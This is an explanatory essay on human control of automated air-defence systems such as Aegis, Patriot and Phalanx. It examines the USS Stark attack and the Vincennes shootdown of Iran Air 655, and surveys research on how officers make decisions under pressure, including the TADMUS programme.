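| Manual identification | Manual identification | Tracks objects | Gives each track an identity |
| IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrine | Automatic identification | Also assigns identities; Aegis can also remove false tracks | Monitors the results |
| Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement | Also picks out threats | Orders each shot |
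| Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement | Also fires at threats that meet set criteria | Can halt an engagement |

Aegis crews can still identify tracks by hand when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy training and doctrine have favoured human decisions, while Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot.

In the automatic modes, people still decide a good deal, but they do so earlier, when they choose the criteria and activate the mode. If an unexpected aircraft then meets the criteria, they have in effect approved a shot at it without seeing it.

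Phalanx, the close-in gun that saved USS Gravely, can search for, track, evaluate and fire at a target on its own. Navies developed weapons of this kind after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles in 1967. According to Bode and Watts, air-defence systems generally have a manual mode, in which an operator authorises the launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires at whatever meets its programmed criteria. Britain's Ministry of Defence describes the criteria for Phalanx as "very limited parameters".

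In 2014 Lord Astor, answering a parliamentary question for the ministry, said that in British operations a human assesses every target and authorises every release of weapons. He named Phalanx as an exception, but only to the practice of having a human acquire the target as well. When Phalanx is in automatic mode, his claim about authorisation can be true only if switching that mode on counts as authorisation. "A human authorised it" can therefore mean either that someone judged a particular target or that someone turned on a machine that would fire at anything matching a description.

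### Approval, veto and supervision

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode and Aegis's Auto SM, the system doesn't fire until a person approves. Where the crew has only a veto, a system fires unless somebody stops it in time.

The difference between requiring approval and allowing only a veto matters most when the operator is slow, distracted or unsure. An operator who does nothing will let an attacker through if the system needs approval, but will allow a shot at a friendly contact if the system fires unless vetoed. Whoever chooses the mode therefore also chooses which error a hesitant crew will make, usually before anyone has seen the contact.

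Bode and Watts argue that when a system works at machine speed, a requirement for approval becomes, in practice, a time-restricted veto. They are right about an operator who routinely approves every recommendation, because he only really makes a decision when he refuses, and he has only a few seconds to find a reason to. Taken literally, though, the claim is wrong, because an operator who runs out of time without approving has not fired.

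An operator may also have a veto but too little time to use it. Bode and Watts report that many close-in systems, including the Dutch-built Goalkeeper gun and the Russian Pantsir, take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. In that time an operator would have to notice the new track, identify it, decide that the system was wrong and reach the control. A single radio call and reply could take longer. The operator supervising the system therefore has no practical chance to stop a mistaken shot at a contact that appears without warning. He can still prevent one he anticipates, for instance by switching off automatic mode before a friendly helicopter lands.

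People disagree about whether this is acceptable. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has said that Phalanx and the Israeli Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, target munitions rather than people, and allow a human override. Bode and Watts reply that control is meaningful only if people deliberate about each target, and that they can't at these speeds.

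The risk of automatic fire depends largely on how many innocent aircraft could meet the criteria. A gun that fires only at fast objects heading for the ship from a mile or two away will rarely target an airliner, and waiting for a person to decide could mean losing the ship. The override is of little use there, but the crew also needs it less. On a missile with a range of 100 kilometres, the same automatic setting covers far more air traffic, and the crew often has minutes to check a target. The campaign's argument is much stronger for Phalanx than it would be for Patriot set to engage aircraft automatically.

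### Twenty-eight systems compared

The six-second figure comes from Bode and Watts's catalogue of public information on 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 countries have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons, eleven defend a wider area, and six are mainly for use against ballistic missiles. The catalogue describes each system's automated features and upgrades and, where Bode and Watts could find the data, its response time and how many targets it can track and engage at once.

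Bode and Watts found that designers had generally added automation in steps, often through software upgrades, and that even the close-in systems of the late 1970s had automatic modes. The Russian S-400, a long-range system that entered service in 2007, reportedly responds in 9 to 10 seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. Designers of an Indian ballistic-missile defence system have described it as so automated that a person may be needed only to call off an interception. Bode and Watts conclude that people now play a smaller part in some decisions to fire, and that each generation of systems has made a smaller part seem normal.

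The catalogue is good evidence of what manufacturers and governments say their systems can do, but much weaker evidence of how crews use them. Bode and Watts acknowledge that many capabilities are secret, that rules of engagement are often unknown, and that a system with an automatic mode may not operate in it. They also note that firms emphasise autonomy when they are selling and play it down when critics ask questions. They chose some of the 28 systems because they had shot down airliners, so the sample is not representative.

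Response time is also an imperfect measure of human control, though Bode and Watts use it as one of their two proxies. If a fast system holds fire until a person approves, its speed leaves the crew more time to think. Speed reduces human control only if the system fires without waiting for approval.

### An automatic identity and a manual trigger

A single scale from "manual" to "automatic" does not show which parts of the job the machine does. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed grading automation separately, from none to full, for each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On their ten-level scale for decisions, a computer at level 4 suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it acts without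 regard to people.

NTDS was designed to gather information with a good deal of human help, do much of the analysis, suggest an action and leave firing to the crew. Phalanx in automatic mode does all four stages by itself. A Patriot set to identify tracks automatically but fire semi-automatically is highly automated in gathering and analysing information, and it recommends targets, but a person fires every missile.

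The operator fires at a contact that the computer has already identified. That identification determines whether the rules of engagement permit a shot, how the track ranks as a threat and sometimes which commander has authority over it. If the identification is wrong, requiring the operator to fire manually protects the aircraft only if the operator has some reason to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the Patriot incidents in Iraq in 2003, a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track while the system was in semi-automatic mode.

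How much protection operators add depends on what other evidence they can check. The identification test in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 41 of 41,000 friendly flights as hostile. If operators saw only the word "hostile" and trusted it, all 41 aircraft would be in danger. If they compared each flag with separate evidence and caught nine errors in ten, about four would still be in danger.

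If the computer used an aircraft's speed and height to choose its label, the crew needs other information, such as a camera image, to check that label independently. Thales, which makes the French Crotale system, says that radar shows only that something is there, while the infrared camera on a recent version can show whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. But Crotale is a short-range weapon, and a camera is much less useful against an aircraft 60 kilometres away. At that distance, the crew may have only a flight schedule and a radio call to check the label against.

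## Why did USS Stark hold fire, and USS Vincennes shoot down an airliner?

On 3 July 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes checked a flight schedule and made radio calls before mistakenly shooting down Iran Air 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Less than fourteen months earlier, in the same waters, the crew of the frigate USS Stark had watched an Iraqi fighter approach and done almost nothing in response until its missiles were seconds away. The deaths on Stark helped shape the orders that Vincennes sailed under.

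### USS Stark, May 1987

Iran and Iraq were at war, and each was attacking ships that traded with the other. Stark was on routine patrol in international waters, outside the war zones the two countries had declared. At 8 p.m. on 17 May, an American radar aircraft warned the ship over a data link that an Iraqi Mirage was approaching, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The attack came about an hour later, shortly after nine.

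The Navy has released Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation report with many passages blacked out (Department of the Navy, 2018). Once Stark's own sensors had found the Mirage, the crew in the CIC tracked it continuously. It changed course and speed several times, coming closer each time. The tactical action officer and others on watch assumed that it would pass harmlessly, no nearer than 11 nautical miles, and prepared to collect data for a routine report. But a Mirage could carry the Exocet anti-ship missile, which had a nominal range of 38 nautical miles. At 30 miles the pilot turned towards the ship. Less than five minutes later one Exocet hit, and a second hit 30 seconds after that.

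Hardly any of the ship's defences were ready. Nobody was at the weapons control officer's console, and the Mirage had fired both missiles before anyone could get there. The technician responsible for one fire-control radar and the Phalanx gun had left the CIC on personal business, and both systems were on standby. The other fire-control radar was searching, but nobody locked it on to anything until the last seconds. Just before the first hit, the crew armed the chaff launchers, which release clouds of decoy material.

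The captain, Glenn Brindel, was in his cabin. About 15 minutes before the attack, he had asked why another ship was reporting the Mirage when Stark's radar hadn't detected it, but nobody told him when the radar did. His deputy stood near the tactical action officer for the last five minutes without learning what was happening. Stark did not fire, and 37 of its crew died.

Sharp concluded that the ship could have defended itself without having to "absorb the first hit" if its weapons had been used properly, and he accused Brindel of "laxness", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The newspaper's *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that Brindel and the weapons officer received reprimands instead of courts-martial, and that both asked to leave the Navy.

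Iraqi pilots were hunting ships that carried Iranian oil, so Stark's crew had some reason to expect the Mirage to pass. But they relied on that expectation when deciding whether to prepare, as well as whether to fire. If the Mirage had flown on, they would have lost almost nothing by calling the captain, filling the empty posts and taking Phalanx off standby, so even a one-in-a-hundred chance of attack would have justified those steps.

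### Orders after Stark

After the attack, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement. The revision clarified that they could act when someone showed hostile intent, and stressed that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and people. Admiral Crowe describes the changes in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually known as the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry.

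The principle was probably older than the attack on Stark. A standing order for the force contained the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack", and another page of the same document is dated September 1986. So the change seems to have been mainly in emphasis, but every captain now knew what had happened to Stark's crew and to Brindel's career.

The rules still required positive identification before a ship declared an aircraft hostile and fired at it. They made an exception for an aircraft that showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act, and a crew could apply it if they read a steady approach as hostile intent. Another order required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The standing order also warned that a suicide attacker, the most serious threat, would probably look "normal" until the moment of attack. An aircraft leaving Iran was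 therefore assumed to be an enemy from the start, and behaving like an airliner was not enough to clear it.

Events in 1988 made these orders feel more urgent. On 18 April, American and Iranian forces fought in the southern Gulf, and eleven Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. In late June, Iran moved at least one F-14, a more capable fighter, to Bandar Abbas, and F-14s then flew there every day until 2 July. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend of 4 July.

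The crew of the Vincennes could have expected a warplane or an airliner, depending on whether they thought about the contacts that ships usually challenged or about all the air traffic in the region. In the month before the shootdown, American ships there issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But at least 1,775 airline flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in one week that July.

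### The morning of 3 July 1988

Times below are in GMT and distances in nautical miles. Early that morning the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery reported thirteen Iranian gunboats near merchant ships, and a senior officer sent Vincennes north to investigate. At 06:15 the crew of Vincennes's helicopter reported that some of the boats had fired at them. The two ships closed on the boats at high speed, and Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, asked permission to engage. The force commander first checked whether the boats were leaving, and Vincennes reported that they were closing. The ships opened fire at 06:43.

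Rogers concentrated on the boats and relied on his air-warfare adviser, an experienced officer sitting beside him, for the air picture. The adviser was also responsible for talking to the force commander by radio. Fogarty's team used the ship's data tapes and testimony to reconstruct what happened next.

- 06:47: Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Vincennes's radar detected it 47 miles away, at 900 feet, and an operator gave it the standard "assumed enemy" label, which Crowe calls "unidentified assumed hostile". Several people thought they heard the ship's signals-intelligence room report a fighter. The room denied having done so.
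- 06:48: The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable. An Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft to the west answered a challenge and said it would stay away from the ship.
- 06:49: Vincennes challenged the new contact for the first time, on the military distress frequency, at a range of 40 miles.
- 06:50: The ship made its first call on the civil distress frequency. The identification supervisor announced a Mode 2 transponder reply with code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and another operator attached the label "F-14" to the track. One of the ship's two guns jammed.
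- 06:51: The air-warfare adviser told the force commander that an F-14 was 28 miles away and that Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless it turned. The commander agreed, but told him to warn it first. An officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. At about this time the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its working gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks.
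- 06:52: The contact reached 20 miles. Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions to confirm that it was a fighter.
- 06:53: USS Sides, a frigate 18 miles from Vincennes, broadcast the last warning on the civil frequency. The heights that Rogers heard were correct until the contact was about 15 miles away, at 06:53:45. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the senior officers, began to report that it was descending.
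- 06:54: Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 and 18 seconds later, and the first hit the airliner at 06:54:43, 8 miles away and 13,500 feet up.

Crowe put the closing speed at five to six miles a minute, so the crew had ten to twelve seconds per mile. The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. Rogers had less than five minutes after learning of a possible threat, or about three minutes and 40 seconds by Fogarty's count. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of descent and the decision to fire.

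Rogers thought he had run out of time. His Standard missiles were less likely to work inside 10 miles, and an F-14 carrying the Maverick missile might be able to fire from 13. He had waited while the aircraft closed from 20 miles to about 11, which gave his crew roughly another minute and a half. The most striking evidence they received in that time was a false report that the aircraft was descending.

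Some of the crew were also struggling with their consoles. One operator pressed a button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times, but the request didn't go through because a junior officer, the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator, hadn't completed the authorisation. That officer kept pressing "engage" when he needed to choose a weapon. He pressed the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key.

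### What the tapes recorded

Aegis records its radar data and many of its operators' button presses. Navy analysts read the tapes from Vincennes and found the data excellent. The tapes showed the aircraft climbing, and the crew of USS Sides had also seen it climb.

| | What the ship's system recorded | What members of the crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
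| Speed | Rising gradually from 232 to 385 knots | Rising to about 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode 3, code 6760, and no Mode 2 | Mode 2, code 1100, with Mode 3, code 6675 |
| Course | Between 202 and 211 degrees | Veering into an attack position |
| Position | Inside the airway, 3.35 miles from its centreline | Off the path that airliners normally took |

The crew were right that the aircraft was speeding up, as an airliner does when it climbs. But its speed was little help in identifying its type, because an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s had patrolled at 350 to 400. Height was a much better clue, and Fogarty called it "one of the most useful indicators" that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

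The airway was 20 miles wide, so the airliner was well inside it. The display in front of the air-warfare adviser showed the airway as a single line in slightly the wrong place. Rogers had seen airliners keep close to the centreline and thought that being three or four miles off it was unusual.

Some of the wrong figures may come from real readings that people later placed at the wrong moment. One supervisor remembered a height of 7,800 feet at a range of 6 miles. The aircraft did pass through that height as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Such later readings can't explain the reports of descent that reached Rogers before he fired. Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that the tapes are much better evidence of what the aircraft did than of who said what, because the ship didn't record its internal voice circuits.

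### The Mode 2 reply and the unanswered calls

The Airbus had no Mode 2 transponder, so the Mode 2 reply must have come from somewhere else. Fogarty's explanation depends on the range gate, a setting that limits IFF replies to those from a certain band of distances. When an operator on Vincennes selected a track and queried it, the gate did not follow the aircraft, so he had to move it by hand.

The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the gate stayed near the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered the query, and its code would have appeared on the supervisor's indicator as if the airliner had sent it. Such a signal would not normally travel so far along the surface, but that day a layer of air over the sea was bending radio waves and greatly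 extending the ship's detection range. Fogarty's team never identified the aircraft that replied, so this explanation is probable but unproven.

Aegis's automatic queries never drew a Mode 2 reply from the airliner. The tactical information coordinator queried it again after the announcement and got only Mode 3. The lack of a Mode 2 reply didn't rule out a fighter, but it should have made the crew less confident in the F-14 label, which nobody removed.

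The airliner's silence on the radio also had an innocent explanation. American ships broadcast five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one. The force had briefed arriving ships that airliners wouldn't answer on the military frequency, so they could expect a reply to at most four of the nine calls. The pilots had to talk to two air traffic control units as they climbed, and Fogarty thought they probably weren't listening to the civil distress frequency.

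Fogarty also found the warnings ambiguous, because they addressed an "unknown aircraft" by its course, speed and position. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June a British Airways crew near Dubai had acknowledged challenges from USS Halyburton, turned as the ship directed, and almost collided with another airliner. Crowe still called the Iranian crew's failure to monitor the frequency and respond "significantly negligent".

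### "Scenario fulfillment"

The tactical information coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending while his display showed it climbing. Fogarty, advised by Navy medical experts on combat stress, explained this as "scenario fulfillment", which means unconsciously distorting information to fit a story one already believes.

On this account, the Mode 2 announcement convinced the coordinator that the contact was an F-14. He assumed that an F-14 that ignored warnings and kept coming was attacking and might well dive, and he unconsciously rejected the figures that didn't fit. He also feared that the officers would forget the aircraft while they fought the boats, so he reported it at every gap in the conversation, and by the end he was shouting.

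The petty officer's reports reached Rogers because nobody checked them. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and left a less experienced officer as the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator. Fogarty thought the petty officer saw the coordinator as a weak leader and began to lead in his place. The air-warfare adviser passed the reported descent on to Rogers as fact. Rogers testified, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and added that he knew these people to be reliable.

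Fogarty wrote only that stress and distorted data "may have played a major role", and he recommended a study of stress in the crews of modern warships. The Navy later funded a research programme on decisions under stress. Five psychologists who testified to Congress for the American Psychological Association in October 1988 were more confident than Fogarty, although they were working from his report and its endorsements. They blamed "predictable failings" of judgement under intense stress combined with complex technology.

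Rogers rejected this explanation. According to Roberts, Rogers later published a passage from a Navy medical team that had visited the crew. The team called it "highly implausible" that five or more people would share the same misperception. This is a good objection if the five read their displays independently. Crowe, who counted the coordinator and three others, doubted that they had. If they all heard the same man announce a descent, their agreement adds little evidence.

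Other explanations are less psychological. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have read out only ranges, which others took for heights, or might have mixed up the two himself. This is quite plausible, because as the aircraft closed from 15 miles to 10, its range in miles fell through 15, 14 and 13 while its height in thousands of feet rose through 11, 12 and 13. A listener who took "fourteen, thirteen, twelve" for heights would conclude that the aircraft was diving.

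Another explanation for the reported descent is that the crew may have confused two track numbers. Vincennes had first called the airliner 4474, and the system then adopted 4131, the number that Sides had given it. Within a few minutes the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for an American strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain, argued in a 1992 thesis that the crew had called up the old number and watched the other aircraft descend. The tapes partly support this. At 06:52 an operator did select 4474, which was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 or 450 that several people remembered for the airliner. But the Department of Defense's timeline shows only that one operator doing so, for five seconds, which does little to explain why several people remembered a descent.

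Expectation probably does more to explain why the false report that the airliner was descending persisted than how it arose. A misheard range or a reused track number could have produced the first report, and people who already believed they were facing an F-14 then had little reason to question it.

### Did the mistakes matter?

Crowe accepted that the crew had made mistakes but argued that none was critical. He reasoned that an attacker might send a Mode 3 code or no code at all, might fly in an airway to disguise itself, and could still attack from 13,000 feet at a range of 9 miles. Even without the F-14 label, the contact would have been "assumed hostile". In his view, the critical facts were that the ship was in a fight, an aircraft from a military airfield was closing on it without answering, and time was short. He concluded that, given what Rogers believed, "there was no other prudent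 or responsible course".

The other two senior officers who wrote about the case also cleared Rogers, but gave the errors more weight. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crist censured one officer, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure after Crowe recommended cancelling it, according to Department of Defense documents.

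Crowe is right that no single cue could have ruled out an attacker, but he considers the cues separately. An attacker could fly in an airway, send a civil code or climb steadily as it approached, but an aircraft that does all three is much more likely to be an airliner than one that does only one of them. Suppose an airliner is twice as likely as an attacker to show each cue, and the three cues are independent. An airliner is then eight times as likely as an attacker to show all three. If the contact was equally likely to be either before the cues were considered, the chance that it is hostile falls to 11%.

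The F-14 label also changed how many lives a mistaken shot seemed to put at risk. If holding fire against an attacker would kill 37 people, as it did on Stark, firing reduces expected deaths only above a certain probability of attack. That threshold is 89% if the alternative is an airliner with 290 people aboard, and 5% if it is a harmless two-man fighter. Rogers couldn't know how many people were aboard, and he may have feared losing far more than 37 of his own crew. But once he believed the contact was a fighter, he had no reason to weigh the lives of passengers.

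Fogarty listed sixteen factors behind the decision to fire. The tapes contradict the reported Mode 2 reply and descent, and don't support the reported veer or attack manoeuvre. Several other factors, including the April fighting, the holiday warnings and the memory of Stark, were reasons to be alert but were unrelated to this aircraft's behaviour. Rogers held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because it was emitting no radar signals, but an F-14 could fly with its radar off.

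If Crowe was right that the crew would have fired even without their mistakes, the orders deserve more of the blame. Under those orders, an airliner leaving Iran was an assumed enemy, and it could lose that label only by answering a radio call its pilots probably never heard. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but Crist said he would order a correction to the instruction to label "all" tracks from Iran as assumed enemies.

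### The critics and USS Sides

The harshest criticism came in July 1992 from John Barry of Newsweek and Roger Charles, a retired Marine officer. As Roberts summarises their article, they accused the Navy of covering up "a naval fiasco" involving an "overeager captain" and panicked crewmen. They stressed that Vincennes had been in Iranian territorial waters and quoted sailors who called it a "Robocruiser" looking for trouble.

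According to the declassified text of Fogarty's findings, Vincennes entered Iran's territorial waters during the fight with the boats, although the first challenge to the airliner had described the ship as being in international waters. The rules allowed a ship to pursue attackers there only while they remained an imminent threat. Fogarty judged that Rogers had applied the rules correctly. Early accounts also described Vincennes as rushing to help a merchant ship under attack, but no merchant ship had asked for help that morning.

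The ship's position affected how much time the crew had, though it was not evidence of what the airliner was. Every ten miles closer to Bandar Abbas left them almost two minutes less. Crowe treated the lack of time as something Rogers could not control, which was true by 06:50 but less so earlier, when Rogers decided how far to pursue the boats.

The charge of overeagerness is harder to settle. Rogers closed on the boats quickly and asked permission to fire on them, but then let the supposed F-14 come nine miles closer than the range at which he had permission to shoot it down. Roberts also notes reports that Fogarty's team never interviewed some important witnesses, including the surface-warfare commander in Bahrain.

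The crew of USS Sides were watching the same aircraft. Their captain saw it at 11,000 feet, decided it was no threat and turned his attention to the Iranian P-3. Two of his crew judged from the first aircraft's transponder code that it was an Iranian airliner and remembered telling the tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing them. Another crewman described excitement and shouting in the CIC about a commercial aircraft.

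This shows that a crew could read the data correctly at the time. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to Vincennes, because the aircraft was flying past Sides, not towards it, and Sides was not fighting gunboats. The captain of Sides also judged the aircraft harmless partly because the F-14 had limited ability to attack ships, so he may have been dismissing a fighter instead of recognising an airliner. Some of his crewmen did recognise an airliner, but like the officer on Vincennes who said "possible COMAIR", they had trouble getting anyone to act on it.

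### The missing sign of climb or descent

Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that nobody had advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type. Although the sensors worked very well, the large displays that Rogers and his senior officers watched could show a track's position, course, speed and identity, but not its current height. To follow a climb, someone had to select the aircraft and read successive heights from a small panel of text on a console.

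Crowe and the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, visited a mock-up of the Aegis control room and watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown. Crowe concluded that a captain needed to be able to separate crucial information from the rest without looking back and forth between displays. He asked the Navy to consider showing on the large display whether a contact was ascending or descending. Fogarty wanted the option of showing altitude there, and a range gate that would follow the selected track automatically. Later writers have also examined the crew's organisation and the system's software.

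A better display might not have saved the airliner, because by Crowe's argument Rogers could have fired at a climbing aircraft too. But it would have let him see that the man shouting that the aircraft was diving was wrong. The correct height was available on the console directly in front of Rogers's air-warfare adviser, but the adviser didn't look at it.

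## How do experienced officers judge a contact under pressure?

Officers can miss a correct height on a console because what they look at depends on what they already think the contact is. Since the mid-1980s, psychologists have studied how experienced people, including officers of Aegis cruisers, make urgent decisions. They found that these people recognise the situation as one of a familiar kind and do what usually works, rarely comparing options.

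### Recognition-primed decisions

The American psychologist Gary Klein first worked out how experienced officers decide under pressure by studying fire officers. In 1986 he and two colleagues studied more than 30 difficult incidents and questioned the commanders about 156 decisions. The commanders had made more than 80% of their decisions in under a minute. In *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, Klein (1997) recalls that the team expected the commanders to compare a few options and was surprised when they reported comparing none.

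Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model. For an air-defence officer, it would work like this:

1. The officer matches the contact to a pattern he knows. A contact that leaves a hostile coast low and fast and turns towards the ship looks like an attack.
2. The match tells him what should happen next, which cues matter, what he can realistically achieve and what people usually do in this situation.
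3. If he has any doubt about the usual response, he runs it through in his mind. He might imagine warning the aircraft again and ask himself whether he would still have time to shoot.
4. If the plan works in his imagination, he carries it out. If it has a flaw, he tries to fix it, and if he can't, he moves on to the next most typical response.

When a contact doesn't fit a familiar pattern, or departs from the one it seemed to fit, the officer has to work out what is happening before choosing an action.

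Under classical decision theory, the officer would instead list his options (fire, warn, turn the ship, wait), estimate the probability and value of each outcome, and pick the option with the highest expected value. The threshold for firing is a small example. The method finds the best option if the estimates are right. An officer with 47 seconds has neither the estimates nor the time, so he uses recognition to find the first option that is good enough.

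Klein still thinks comparing options suits novices, people with plenty of time, and people who must justify their choice to others. These criteria conflict for a captain deciding whether to shoot down an unidentified aircraft, who has very little time but may have to justify his choice to an inquiry.

The model depends on the first option usually being good. Klein and three colleagues tested this with 16 chess players, who thought aloud while looking at four positions. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves worth playing, or about one in six. Of the 64 moves the players thought of first, 41 were among those 20. In an earlier study, strong players blundered no more often with six seconds a move than with two and a half minutes, while weaker players' blunder rate rose from 11% to 25%.

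Chess is a favourable test, though, because the players see the whole board, the pieces are what they appear to be, and a bad move is soon punished. An air-defence officer sees only part of the situation, through faulty instruments, and may serve for twenty years without meeting a real attacker.

### Decisions aboard Aegis cruisers

Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, looked for the same behaviour at sea. They interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel using the Critical Decision method, a semi-structured interview about a difficult incident the person took part in. The interviews produced 14 incidents containing 183 decisions, and 103 of those decisions were about what was going on.

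Kaempf published a further analysis with Klein, Thordsen and Wolf in 1996. Klein gives these shares from it:

| Decision | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? (103 decisions) | Matching features to a known pattern | 87% |
| | Building a story that explains the evidence | 12% |
| What should we do? (78 decisions) | Taking an action without deliberate evaluation | 78% |
| | Running one action through in the mind | 18% |
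| | Comparing options | 4% |

When a contact's features didn't make sense together, officers built a story to explain them. In one incident they explained the erratic course of an unidentified aircraft by supposing it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier. Story building was rare, but in several incidents it was the most important part of the decision.

This is fairly good evidence that officers seldom compare options, but it has two weaknesses. The officers described their thinking after the event, and might not have remembered briefly weighing two options. Klein had also devised the model that the study supported. But another team questioned electronic-warfare technicians during a simulated task, when memory mattered much less, and found comparisons in only two of 38 decisions.

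The interviews provide much less evidence about whether recognition gives the right answer. The researchers coded how officers reached their decisions, and an officer who misidentifies an airliner by matching features uses the same method as one who identifies it correctly.

### The cues officers use

To find out which features officers match, researchers ran a series of interviews and experiments with US Navy personnel who had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence posts. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarise the results. Participants drew on 18 cues in all but typically used only 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The researchers weighted each cue by how often and how early participants used it. The six heaviest, in order, were:

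1. the country or place the aircraft came from
2. its IFF reply
3. intelligence reports
4. its height
5. how close it was to an airway
6. its radar emissions.

Speed, course and distance ranked lower. These weights measure how much attention a cue gets, which may differ from how well it separates attackers from airliners. The crew of Vincennes believed that the top three cues all pointed to a fighter. Height was better evidence than any of them but ranked only fourth.

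Participants first guessed the type of aircraft. Each type had a "template", the researchers' term for a set of cues to check, a range of expected values for each cue, and a starting threat level. Participants who thought the aircraft was an airliner checked a different but overlapping set of cues from those who thought it was a warplane. They then raised or lowered the threat level. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots added 0.2 to the threat rating on a scale from 1 to 7, while 500 knots added 1.8.

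When a cue conflicted with the template, participants kept the template, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone switched to another. In about 36% of the cases with unexpected data, participants offered an explanation, such as an innocent cause or a guess at the pilot's intent. A conflict in just one of the top six cues could change the threat rating, but the overall pattern of the data seemed to have little influence.

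The researchers turned these findings into a computer program and compared its ratings with those of 17 experienced participants. The correlation was 0.71, so the program accounted for about half the variation in their ratings. The reported significance level would fit a comparison of only about ten tracks, so this is a rough check. It also measures how well the program agrees with people, who can themselves misjudge aircraft.

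### How a wrong pattern survives

An officer who picks the wrong template may not look at the cues that would correct it, because the template determines which cues he checks. He may also explain away, one by one, any pieces of contrary evidence he does notice.

An officer who explains away each conflicting cue as it arrives is weighing the cues separately, as Crowe did after the loss of Iran Air 655. If he starts out 80% sure that a contact is hostile, four independent facts that are each twice as likely to be true of a harmless aircraft as of an attacker should lower that to 20%. If he explains each one away, he will still be 80% sure.

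Klein's model allows for doubt, but only if something surprises the officer enough to make him reassess what is happening. Four facts that each conflict slightly with his first judgement may never do that if they arrive one at a time during a gunfight.

Dropping a pattern at the first piece of conflicting evidence would be just as bad. Data in a CIC are often wrong, so even the true explanation will usually conflict with something on the screen, and an attacker could escape suspicion by doing one odd thing. An officer needs to be able to explain away some evidence while keeping track of how much.

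### The TADMUS programme

After the loss of Iran Air 655, the US Navy began a research programme on stress called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* (McCarthy, Johnston and Paris) also traces the programme to the attack on Stark. The Office of Naval Research sponsored work on displays and training.

Researchers first tested experienced teams on existing equipment in simulated operations near a coast, and Hutchins and Kowalski reported early results in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) list the mistakes that such tests revealed in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one track's behaviour to another. Some kept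 their first assessment of a threat throughout the scenario, whatever they learned later. Several of these errors resemble those on Vincennes, but these officers were in no physical danger, so ordinary limits of memory and attention may explain more of such errors than fear does.

Morrison and colleagues designed a display for the captain and the tactical action officer to reduce the load on memory. They decided that it should leave the decisions to people and present data the ship already had in a more useful form. Its main parts were:

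- **Track profile:** a graph of the aircraft's height and distance over time, which also showed the reach of its weapons and the ship's.
- **Track summary:** the aircraft's current data in one place. A later version had an arrow showing whether it was climbing, level or descending.
- **Response manager:** a chart of the planned warnings and other actions, showing when each was due.
- **Basis for assessment:** the evidence for and against treating the track as a threat, with the assumptions each view required.

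The track profile was meant to help officers recognise a pattern at a glance. The basis for assessment was meant for the rarer cases in which they had to build a story, and it showed them contrary evidence even if they had not looked for it.

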